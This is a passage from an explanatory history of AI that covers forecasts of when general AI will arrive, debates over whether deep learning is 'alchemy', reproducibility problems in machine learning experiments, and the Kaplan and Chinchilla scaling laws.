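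Armstrong and Sotala expected to find poor forecasts because research on expertise finds that experts do well at repetitive tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out every day, but someone who forecasts the first general intelligence makes one prediction and may not live to check it. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between grind and insight. Project managers can estimate how long a large amount of known work will take, but nobody can estimate when a new idea will come. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for so long that they thought a proof was probably not close. Many forecasters assumed that AI would arrive when computers matched the brain's processing speed. This assumption treats the whole problem as grind, but few of them argued that no new ideas were needed.

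Armstrong and Sotala checked two popular jokes about the field. The first is that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that AI is always about twenty years away. They found that 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions were for AI to arrive in 16 to 25 years, and concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

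That conclusion about experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, which Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, found when she checked the data (Grace 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. In a post of the same title, Sotala (2016) explained that the error came from a misunderstanding about what his codes for the data meant. He pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because they had published their data.

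The error affects who counted as an expert, but the cluster remains when the two groups are combined, with 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) falling between 16 and 25 years ahead. Gaps of fifty years between forecasts also remain common. Some of this disagreement may arise because forecasters were predicting different kinds of AI. Armstrong had to reduce every prediction to a single date for human-level AI, and when a forecaster had mentioned only partial or superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged.

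### Asking how far the field has come

Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier worked in AI, thought researchers might be better at judging the past than the future. He asked people with about twenty years in the field how far their own subfield had come in that time towards human-level ability. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that his former area, reasoning with probabilities, had come 5 to 10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. Most of the people he asked after 2012 also gave figures under 10%. At a constant rate, 5% in twenty years would leave 380 years to go, and 10% would leave 180. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* explains that this simple extrapolation puts human-level AI more than a century away.

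Each respondent to Hanson's question had to invent a scale, because nobody had defined what counted as 5% of the way to human-level vision. The answers also depended heavily on whom he asked. AI Impacts put a similar question to a larger group in 2016, and its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same arithmetic to both sets of answers.

| Respondents | Years until human-level AI, if progress continues at the same rate |
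|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey, 2012–2017 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, people with at least 20 years in their subfield | 142 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 |
| 2016 survey, those judging deep learning or machine learning as a whole | 32 |

The assumption of a steady rate matters just as much. Two-thirds of the people in the 2016 survey said progress was speeding up, as did 44% of those in Hanson's survey who answered that question. Suppose a subfield covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, and each decade brought twice the progress of the one before. The most recent decade then contributed 3.3%, and the next four would contribute about 7, 13, 27 and 53%. The same estimate of past progress therefore gives just under forty years to finish the work, instead of 380 at a steady rate.

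Hanson's method also conflicted with the dates researchers gave when asked directly, which were usually thirty or forty years away. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggested that his small sample might have drawn on slow subfields or people who were hard to impress. The later figures fit that explanation, but they don't show which group judged correctly.

### Every task and every job

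The early surveys that asked for dates had mostly drawn on whoever was easy to reach, such as the audience at a conference on AGI. MIRI considered most of them too biased to be useful. AI Impacts improved on this by writing to everyone who had recently published at leading machine learning conferences, and it repeated the exercise on a growing scale. The researchers gave some people a question about tasks and others a question about jobs. The first group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second estimated when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. These are the dates by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance:

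| Survey | Responses | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | about 2060 | about 2137 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better than people, they can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. Both questions were about what machines could do, so the time employers would need to adopt the machines can't explain the gap.

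The order of the questions may explain some of the difference. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* pointed out that the second group had first estimated dates for four occupations, then for one they expected to be especially late, and only then for all occupations. Having put truck drivers at one date and surgeons at a later one, they may have felt obliged to put the last job much later still. This is plausible, but if the order of the questions can move a forecast by seventy years, the respondents had no firm estimate to begin with. The answers also changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, with the date for tasks moving 13 years closer and the date for occupations 48 years closer.

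The same community did much better on specific, near-term questions. Researchers in the 2016 survey had also predicted when AI would reach milestones such as playing poker well enough to win the World Series. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared these predictions with events and found that the researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late, mostly by small margins. Twelve milestones is a small sample, but the result suggests that AI researchers know something about the future of their field. They could picture what winning at poker involved and had seen recent programs attempt it, but nobody had that kind of evidence about a machine that does everything.

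### Forecasting from failure alone

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when general AI might arrive while ignoring nearly everything about how the research was going. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) used little more than the fact that people had been trying to build it since 1956 and had not yet succeeded.

In the simplest version, each year is one attempt at building AGI, and every attempt has the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster guesses 1/T for the first year and lowers the estimate after every failure, because each failure is some evidence that the problem is hard. Under a standard choice of prior (the spread of belief before any evidence), the estimate for the next year after n failures is 1/(T + n). Someone who starts at 1/2 goes to 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two.

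The chance of failing for another m years is then a product of fractions:

(T + n − 1)/(T + n) × (T + n)/(T + n + 1) × … × (T + n + m − 2)/(T + n + m − 1)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (T − 1 + n)/(T − 1 + n + m). The chance of at least one success in those m years is the remainder:

m/(T − 1 + n + m)

By 2026 there had been 70 years of attempts. Assuming that all of them failed, the formula gives these chances of success over ten years:

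| Assumed chance in the first year | First ten years, as seen in 1956 | Next ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure greatly lower the forecast of an optimist who began at 1 in 2, but barely change the forecast of someone who began at 1 in 300. The optimist's forecast is still nearly five times the other, only because the two made different guesses about 1956. They agree completely about the history since then. After these failures, no starting value in this version of the model gives a forecast above 12.5%. Anyone who thinks AGI is likely within ten years therefore needs evidence about what current systems can do or how fast they are improving, or needs to reject the model.

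A year in the 1950s, when a few dozen people worked on AI, was a much smaller attempt than a year in the 2020s, so Davidson also tried counting researcher-years and the amount of computing used. In a fast-growing field, the next fifteen years may contain more work than all the years so far, so past failures count for less. Davidson combined these approaches and put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, though other plausible choices gave results from 1% to 18%.

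One reader, commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method by the research group Epoch AI, rejected the whole approach, arguing that there was no clear "first trial" and so no sensible probability to give it. This objection is hard to answer for AI, because nobody can say which of the 1956 programs was an attempt at general intelligence or how likely it was to succeed. Another reader, commenting on Davidson's own *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, thought the estimate was too low. This reader argued that the number of people who wonder about the date of AGI has been growing exponentially, so most of them will live shortly before it arrives, and someone wondering about it now should expect to be one of them. But people could have made the same argument whenever interest was growing, including during the expert systems boom,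 and they would have been wrong.

### Yudkowsky and the missing fire alarm

Many AI researchers estimated the arrival of AGI more informally. They did not know how to build a general intelligence, found it exhausting to get existing systems to work at all, and saw every day how stupid those systems could be, so they concluded that AGI was decades away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, attacked this inference in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

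His title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke slowly entered the room. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He predicted that AGI would have no equivalent. People would be able to explain away each sign of it, as they had after Deep Blue by deciding that chess needed less intelligence than they had thought.

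Yudkowsky argued that not knowing how to build something feels much the same fifty years before it is built as two years before. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. The difficulty of current work is also a poor guide to how far away the goal is, because tools improve. Yudkowsky thought one graduate student could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

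He also doubted that the confident sceptics based their dates on a model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were sure nobody could do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other was a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. A few months later a new system reached about 70% on the schemas, and by 2019 one had reached 90%.

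Yudkowsky chose flight and fission as examples because they arrived sooner than an expert expected. Nuclear fusion is an opposite case, since fusion power stations have taken longer than the few decades physicists hoped for in the 1950s. He granted that people had also said "decades" when it was true, so his argument weakens confident forecasts of a long wait without supporting a short one. One critic in the discussion of the essay correctly replied that an absence of evidence is still weak evidence. If a field two years from AGI would probably look different from a field fifty years away, then seeing nothing unusual should make the later date somewhat more likely. How much more likely depends on how often such signs appear in advance, which nobody knew because there were no past cases of AGI to count.

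Another commenter compared forecasting AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until it comes up 1. Before every roll, the expected wait is twenty rolls, however many have already failed. The cluster that Armstrong and Sotala found around twenty years therefore doesn't prove bias by itself. A forecaster who believed that AGI had a steady one-in-twenty chance each year would have given the same answer in 1970 and in 2010. But the estimate stays the same only if the forecaster is sure of those odds. Someone who is unsure how many sides the die has, and has watched forty rolls fail, should start to suspect that it has more than twenty, which is the reasoning behind Davidson's formula.

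Yudkowsky expected people to stay afraid of looking foolish if they said AGI was close. He was mostly wrong about that, because by 2026 the heads of large companies were announcing that it had arrived. He was right that no single result would settle the matter, since other researchers looked at the same systems and disagreed.

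## Deep learning and the second charge of alchemy, 2012–2021

In computer vision, a single result did change most researchers' minds. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted images into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per image and failed if none was right. In 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet failed on 15.3% of the test images, while the runner-up failed on 26.2%. Over the next year or two the field switched to deep learning.

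### Features learned from data

The runner-up worked in two stages. The first used SIFT, a method that describes a small patch of an image by recording the directions of its edges. People had designed SIFT by thinking about what matters in a picture. In the second stage, a statistical program learned which descriptions went with which category, so it could use only the information that SIFT had kept.

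AlexNet learned both stages together, starting from raw pixels. It had 60 million weights in eight layers. Five of the layers were convolutional, meaning that they slid the same small detectors across the whole image, so a detector that learned to respond to a whisker in one corner also worked in the others. The network trained on 1.2 million images for five or six days, using two graphics processors made for video games. Its first layer learned to detect edges and patches of colour without anyone specifying those detectors.

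In the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks. The reviewers thought such a paper could give no insight into how to design a vision system. They underestimated how well the networks would work, but they were partly right about the lack of insight. Krizhevsky and colleagues had good reason to use convolution, since objects look much the same wherever they appear in an image, but they made many other design choices by trial and error. Removing any one convolutional layer made the results worse, although each held no more than 1% of the weights. Weight decay, which normally stops a network from memorising its examples, unexpectedly helped this one to learn them. The researchers lowered the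 learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) by hand whenever progress stopped.

They also predicted that results would improve if researchers simply waited for faster processors and bigger datasets. By 2015 error rates had fallen by another factor of three, though deeper networks and new techniques also contributed.

### Rahimi and Recht's complaint

Five years after AlexNet, the machine learning conference NeurIPS, then called NIPS, gave its Test of Time award to Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht for a 2007 paper. In the acceptance lecture, which he had written with Recht, Rahimi said that machine learning "has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Unlike Dreyfus, he was talking about methods that worked. He acknowledged that alchemists had made advances in metallurgy, dyes and glass, but he did not want health care and public debate to depend on systems whose builders could not explain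 them.

Rahimi and Recht gave examples of how fragile those systems could be. One engineer had told them that after another team changed how some software rounded numbers, his network's error rate jumped from under 25% to about 99.97%, and he did not know why.

Another example was a two-layer network that only multiplies and adds, so ordinary algebra can solve its task. On a suitably difficult problem, gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step, reduces the error quickly at first and then very slowly, while an older optimisation method reaches the correct answer. A beginner who saw the error level off would probably blame the network or the data.

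They also complained about batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales the numbers passing between layers so that they keep a similar average and spread. Networks train much faster with it, which its inventors attributed to stopping the inputs to each layer from shifting during training. Rahimi saw little evidence for that explanation. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested it by adding random noise after the rescaling, so that the inputs shifted more than in an ordinary network. The network still trained quickly, so the accepted explanation was probably wrong. The team found that the technique makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, which lets training take larger steps safely.

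### LeCun's reply and the meaning of understanding

LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He pointed out that the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Complaining about deep learning, he wrote, was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. Simon had defended AI in much the same way in 1995.

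The history of technology shows that engineers can make progress without a theory, but not that a theory will always follow. LeCun had better evidence from his own field. Researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years, largely because nobody could prove that training would converge on a good solution, and had worked instead on methods that came with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light. The rejected vision paper was another example of a demand for understanding delaying something useful.

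Rahimi had not asked anyone to give up neural networks, though. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he agreed that alchemical methods were important and said the problem was not a lack of theory. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems about small building blocks, so that a newcomer could learn what an expert like LeCun knew from experience. By this standard, Santurkar's experiment gives some understanding of batch normalisation without any theory of the whole network.

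LeCun had a broader aim. In an abstract for the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* workshop, he described building networks as engineering and understanding them as a kind of physical science, which studies the general properties of what engineers have made. The two men therefore disagreed less about what knowledge would be good to have than about whether lacking it was a scandal. Neither asked for a construction procedure, which would require predicting what a whole system will be able to do.

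Cryptography is one example of a field that has left this stage. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares cryptography before Claude Shannon and the inventors of public-key encryption to alchemy. Cipher designers used to add complications and hope that nobody would break the result. For some modern ciphers, cryptographers can prove that anyone who breaks them could also solve a specific mathematical problem that people have long failed to solve. The proof does not guarantee security, but it identifies exactly what the security depends on. Even some of deep learning's most successful practitioners have accepted that their field has nothing comparable. VentureBeat reported that Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to build AlexNet, also called deep learning alchemy.

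### Ten runs of the same program

If researchers learn what works by experiment, the quality of their experiments matters a lot. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) examined popular methods for training simulated robots to run, hop and swim. They trained one algorithm ten times on a running task called HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, a number that determines the random values a training program uses, including the starting weights. They then divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a researcher using a standard statistical test would have concluded that they came from different algorithms (p = 0.0016).

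That p-value is probably too small, because ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways, and successive measurements of the same run are not independent. But researchers were drawing conclusions from samples just as small. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper on deep reinforcement learning that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. Some reported only their best runs.

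The choice of implementation affected results even more than the random seed. Henderson and colleagues ran three published versions of one algorithm, TRPO, on the same task with the same settings, and the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. A researcher who compared a new method with the third version could report a large improvement. Network size could matter just as much. Another algorithm, PPO, scored 2,790 on the hopping task with a small network and 61 with a larger one.

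A robot's score could also be a misleading measure of what it had learned. In the swimming task, a simulated robot could earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing, and a graph of its rising score would look like successful learning. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommended showing the robot's behaviour as well as its scores.

A later paper by another team, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), reports more than 250,000 experiments on which design choices affect such methods. It also cites an earlier finding that small details of the code explained most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. PPO's inventors had probably misidentified why it worked, but it was still useful, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

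### An old language model, retuned

Language modelling had a similar problem. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the LSTM, a network design from 1997, with two recent designs that had beaten it in published tests. These were the recurrent highway network and NAS, which came from a program that had searched through thousands of possible designs.

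Every design has hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that people choose before training begins. Melis and colleagues had an automatic program tune them for all three, and a single design could take about 1,500 trials. They measured the results by perplexity, which is calculated from the loss. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. These are the results on a standard collection of news text, for networks with between 24 and 28 million weights:

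| Design | Published perplexity | Perplexity after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The oldest design went from last to first. Luck does not explain the reversal, because repeated runs with different random seeds varied by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues considered a gap of 1.0 reliable. On a second collection of text, an LSTM with settings borrowed from the first scored 76.3, slightly worse than the highway network's 75.6 (lower is better). After its settings were tuned on the second collection, the LSTM scored 65.9. The settings therefore mattered far more than the difference between the two designs.

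Melis and colleagues admitted that their setup might favour LSTMs, and they had added a few refinements to the 1997 design. But *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) describes a plainer LSTM, tuned independently by another team, that did even better on the first collection.

### How unequal tuning misleads

Suppose an old method and a new one are equally good. With randomly chosen settings, each method's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. The inventor of the new method spends months on it and tries 100 settings. She tries only five for the old method, because she just needs something to compare with. On average, the best of five attempts will score about 76, and the best of 100 about 82.5. She honestly reports an improvement of more than six points, all of it due to the extra attempts.

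Some of that improvement may be real, in that the new method will keep scoring well with the settings she found, but the old method would have done equally well with the same effort. The rest may be luck with the random seed, which would disappear when someone repeats the run with another seed. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse, and it gets worse when many groups try ideas and publish only the successful ones.

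In the 2018 paper *Winner's Curse?*, D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek, Alex Wiltschko and Rahimi blamed the incentives. Researchers got published by beating earlier results, they argued, and had little reason to find out why a method worked or where it failed. They asked researchers to report how much they tuned each method, remove components one at a time to see which mattered, and include negative results. The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, quoted in MindBlog (2018), also thought that beating a benchmark made a paper easier to publish than explaining how the software worked. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) called for experiments that rule out other explanations, the kind Henderson and Melis had run on other people's results.

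The problem has outlasted the methods that exposed it. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) wrote that generative AI testing was at a crisis point, and they recommended competitions. Most of them worked for Kaggle, which runs such competitions. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed a statistical correction for the winner's curse in tests of language models.

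Deep learning still made real progress. AlexNet led by almost 11 percentage points on test images whose correct labels its builders did not have, and other groups soon reproduced and extended the result. Bad experimental practice mostly affected smaller claims about which change had helped, but builders need those claims to be right to predict what a new design will do.

### The bitter lesson

If researchers couldn't reliably tell which clever ideas had helped, perhaps they were spending too much time on them. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), that general methods which exploit more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples were chess, go, speech recognition and vision. In each, researchers built in what they knew about the subject, which was satisfying and helped at first,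 but progress levelled off and others overtook them with large amounts of search or learning. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it keeps improving after the experts have run out of things to add.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. Convolution, for example, is human knowledge about images, built into the network by hand. People had also spent years collecting and labelling ImageNet.

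Researchers at Google tested the point about convolution in 2020 by training image networks that mostly did without it. These networks were a few percentage points less accurate than good convolutional ones when trained on the 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, but did as well or better when trained on up to 300 million. The results supported both Brooks's claim that the built-in knowledge had been valuable and Sutton's claim that more data and computation could replace it.

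Sutton's argument does not settle the paradigm claim, because it does not estimate how much computation general intelligence needs. Predicting the gains from extra computation became a research subject of its own the following year, with the first scaling laws for language models.

### Learning to design the learner

Jeff Clune, then at Uber and the University of Wyoming, took Sutton's preference for learning much further in his 2019 proposal for AI-generating algorithms. He thought most of the field was following a "manual path", discovering building blocks of intelligence one at a time and assuming somebody would eventually combine them. There might be hundreds of blocks, and engineers would have to make them all work together. Thórisson had the same worry about modules. Clune wanted algorithms to do this work by learning the network's architecture, its learning rules and its training environments.

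Clune could point to one success, the evolution of human intelligence without a designer. But evolution used a whole planet for billions of years, and he did not know how much less computation a better algorithm could use.

He and his colleagues had demonstrated the third part on a small scale. Their program POET generated obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while training walkers to cross them, and sometimes moved a walker from one course to another. Skills learned on one course helped some walkers learn to cross other courses that the same training method could not solve when it started directly on them.

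The evidence on architecture was weaker. NAS came from the kind of search Clune recommended, and after equal tuning it did slightly worse than a design from 1997. But one early search is a limited test, and this one covered only a single component of a network that people had otherwise designed. If Clune's approach worked, it would undermine the paradigm claim but have little effect on the procedure claim, since its builders might understand the resulting mind even less than they understand a present-day network.

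### Marcus's ten limits

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, thought that deep learning might be approaching its limits and would need other techniques to reach general intelligence. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likens his paper to Dreyfus's survey, but Marcus had more experiments to cite. In one experiment, a network trained to play the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly or put a wall in the middle of the screen. In another, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen programs that answered questions about a passage. When they added one irrelevant sentence, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

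Marcus described nine of his ten limits as problems "thus far" and said only that the other, the assumption of a stable world, might be a problem. Later progress therefore shows which of the limits were lasting, but not that he was wrong in 2018.

| Limit in 2018 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Needs too much data | Partly overcome. Models can use a new word after one definition, but training still takes trillions of words. |
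| Learns shallow solutions that transfer poorly | Largely overcome for work with text and code, less so for robots. |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Largely overcome in practice. Models write long programs with many nested parts. |
| Struggles to infer what a text leaves unsaid | Largely overcome. |
| Is not transparent | Remains. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a network, but not most of it. |
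| Does not combine well with prior knowledge | Partly overcome. People can supply facts as text, but cannot write a law of physics into the weights and be sure the model will respect it. |
| Cannot inherently tell causes from correlations | Disputed. Models answer many causal questions well, and critics doubt that they have a general grasp of causes. |
| Assumes a stable world | Partly overcome. Models can look up recent events, but their weights usually stay fixed after training. |
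| Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | Remains. Models make fewer mistakes but still state falsehoods with confidence. |
| Is difficult to engineer with | Remains. Developers still have to test a model to find out how it behaves. |

Marcus illustrated the first limit with an invented word. A "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21, and a person who hears this definition can say at once whether she has any schmisters. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from an explicit definition. Language models now do this easily, although they acquired the ability by training on far more text than any person reads.

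Marcus's predictions about ability have held up worst, and those about what engineers can understand and guarantee have held up best. This weakens the paradigm claim and supports the procedure claim. Marcus could fairly reply that models now use search engines and program interpreters, which are other techniques of the kind he wanted. But even without tools, models can handle most of the problems in the table that researchers have largely overcome.

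### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the computers and software people already have, even if it isn't the best idea. The main ingredients of AlexNet, convolutional layers and a method for training them, were in place by 1989. But ordinary processors did calculations largely one after another, while a neural network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Video games created a market for graphics processors, which could do this. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did a similar job with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

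The hardware lottery also helps to explain what happened after Melis and colleagues restored the LSTM's standing. An LSTM reads text one word at a time, so a graphics processor running it is idle much of the time. The transformer, a design also from 2017, processes all the words of a training passage at once. It soon replaced the LSTM and became the basis of large language models. Hardware only partly explains its success, because it had other advantages, including an easier way to connect distant words.

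Tests can favour an idea in the same way. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that many things besides an algorithm's quality decide whether it appears superior. In results that Henderson and colleagues published, for example, an algorithm called DDPG scored about 5,000 on the running task, against about 1,250 for TRPO, but on the hopping task TRPO won by about 2,970 to 1,630. A researcher could make either one look better by choosing the task.

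Hooker's argument makes deep learning's success weaker evidence against rival methods, since some of them may never have had suitable hardware. It doesn't show that those rivals would have done better if they had. Chips that suit deep learning also make it cheaper, and the paradigm claim is partly about cost. A good fit with existing hardware is therefore a real advantage for a method meant to reach general intelligence at a feasible price, even if the fit came about by accident.

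### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, brought back the comparison with alchemy in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). According to The Decoder, she thought that AI lacked a scientific understanding of intelligence and that four mistaken assumptions kept researchers overconfident.

One was the assumption that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell took this from Dreyfus and cited the text-writing model GPT-3 as a recent system that people had called such a step. Its successors were much more general, so those people now look more right than she does. She was still correct that the inference is unreliable, because people had said the same of Deep Blue, and nobody extended its chess search into a general system.

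Another was that tasks which people find easy will be easy for machines. People can walk down a busy street without thinking, but this was much harder to automate than chess. Much physical work that people find easy is still hard to automate. Conversation was on the same list of hard tasks, but language models have since become good at it.

Mitchell also repeated McDermott's warning about misleading names. She applied it to companies that say their products read or understand, and to benchmarks named after abilities such as "reading comprehension". The programs that Jia and Liang fooled were answering questions from one such benchmark.

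The last assumption was that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cited psychologists who think that human thought depends on having a body. For example, a child who learns to count on her fingers may go on using the parts of her brain that control them to represent numbers, even after she stops moving them. Mitchell did not claim to have proved that a machine needs a body, and said it was unclear whether intelligence could be separated from emotions and common sense. Language models have since learned arithmetic from text written by people, so a machine can acquire such skills without a body, but bodies may still have played a part in creating them.

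## Scaling laws and what builders can predict, 2020–2026

By the time Mitchell complained that AI lacked a scientific understanding of intelligence, developers of language models had learned to make good predictions of one property of their systems, the loss, which is the number that training reduces. The loss on a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token when predicting what came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1 in 100 gives a loss of 4.6. Developers average the loss over a large body of text.

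A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training text and the computation used. With a good one, a builder can choose a target loss, work out how to reach it with the least computation, and reasonably expect training to produce it. But people want a model for what it can do, such as write programs or find mistakes in a contract. Scaling laws therefore give builders a reliable construction procedure only if they can predict from the loss what a model will be able to do.

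### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (another name for weights) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When they plotted loss against size with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell close to a straight line. A straight line on such a graph is a power law, in this case

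L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and the model has plenty of data. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), which is about 0.95, so each doubling removes about 5% of the loss. They found similar laws for data and for computation. The exponent for computation was only 0.05, which means that halving the loss would take about a million times as much. These formulas supplied the estimate that Sutton's bitter lesson had lacked, at least for the loss.

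The details of a network's design had little effect on its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Loosemore's local-global gap remained, but one useful quantity, the loss, followed a simple rule at a coarser level, as in the automata that Israeli and Goldenfeld had studied.

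The analogy has limits because physicists can derive the ideal gas law from the motion of molecules, whereas Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws. This, they said, made it hard to know when to trust the laws. They also found that their formulas contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens. There, the law for computation predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed, so at least one of the two had to fail by that scale.

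### How Chinchilla changed the recipe

A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computation to make the model larger. By their formulas, a developer with ten times the computation should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice to very large models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

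Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models at DeepMind. They estimated the best balance between model size and training data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of computation. Second, they tried a range of sizes at each of nine computation budgets and found which had the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results. With each method, they found that size and data should grow at about the same rate, so a builder with ten times the computation should train a model roughly three times as large on roughly three times as much text.

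Part of the disagreement came from how the learning rate was set. Developers normally lower it gradually over a training run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule of one length for all their models. A model measured partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point. This made the Kaplan results for shorter training misleadingly poor and distorted the estimated trade-off between model size and data.

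The formula from the third method is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

with these terms:

- **E** is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. The fitted value was 1.69.
- **A/N^a** is the extra loss from having only N parameters. The fitted constants were A = 406.4 and a = 0.34.
- **B/D^b** is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The fitted constants were B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

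For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, N^0.34 is about 4,870 and D^0.28 is about 2,520. The two extra terms are 406.4/4,870 = 0.083 and 410.7/2,520 = 0.163. Adding them to 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94, which is equivalent, on average, to choosing each token from about seven equally likely options.

DeepMind trained a model of exactly this size, called Chinchilla, to test the new recipe. It used about as much computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times as large. The formula shows why the smaller one should do better:

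| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.5% correctly, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues had used a model of how design affects performance to choose a new design, and then checked that it worked, as Cohen had asked AI researchers to do in 1991.

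Developers have since deliberately departed from Chinchilla's recipe of 20 training tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, because a small model costs less to run.

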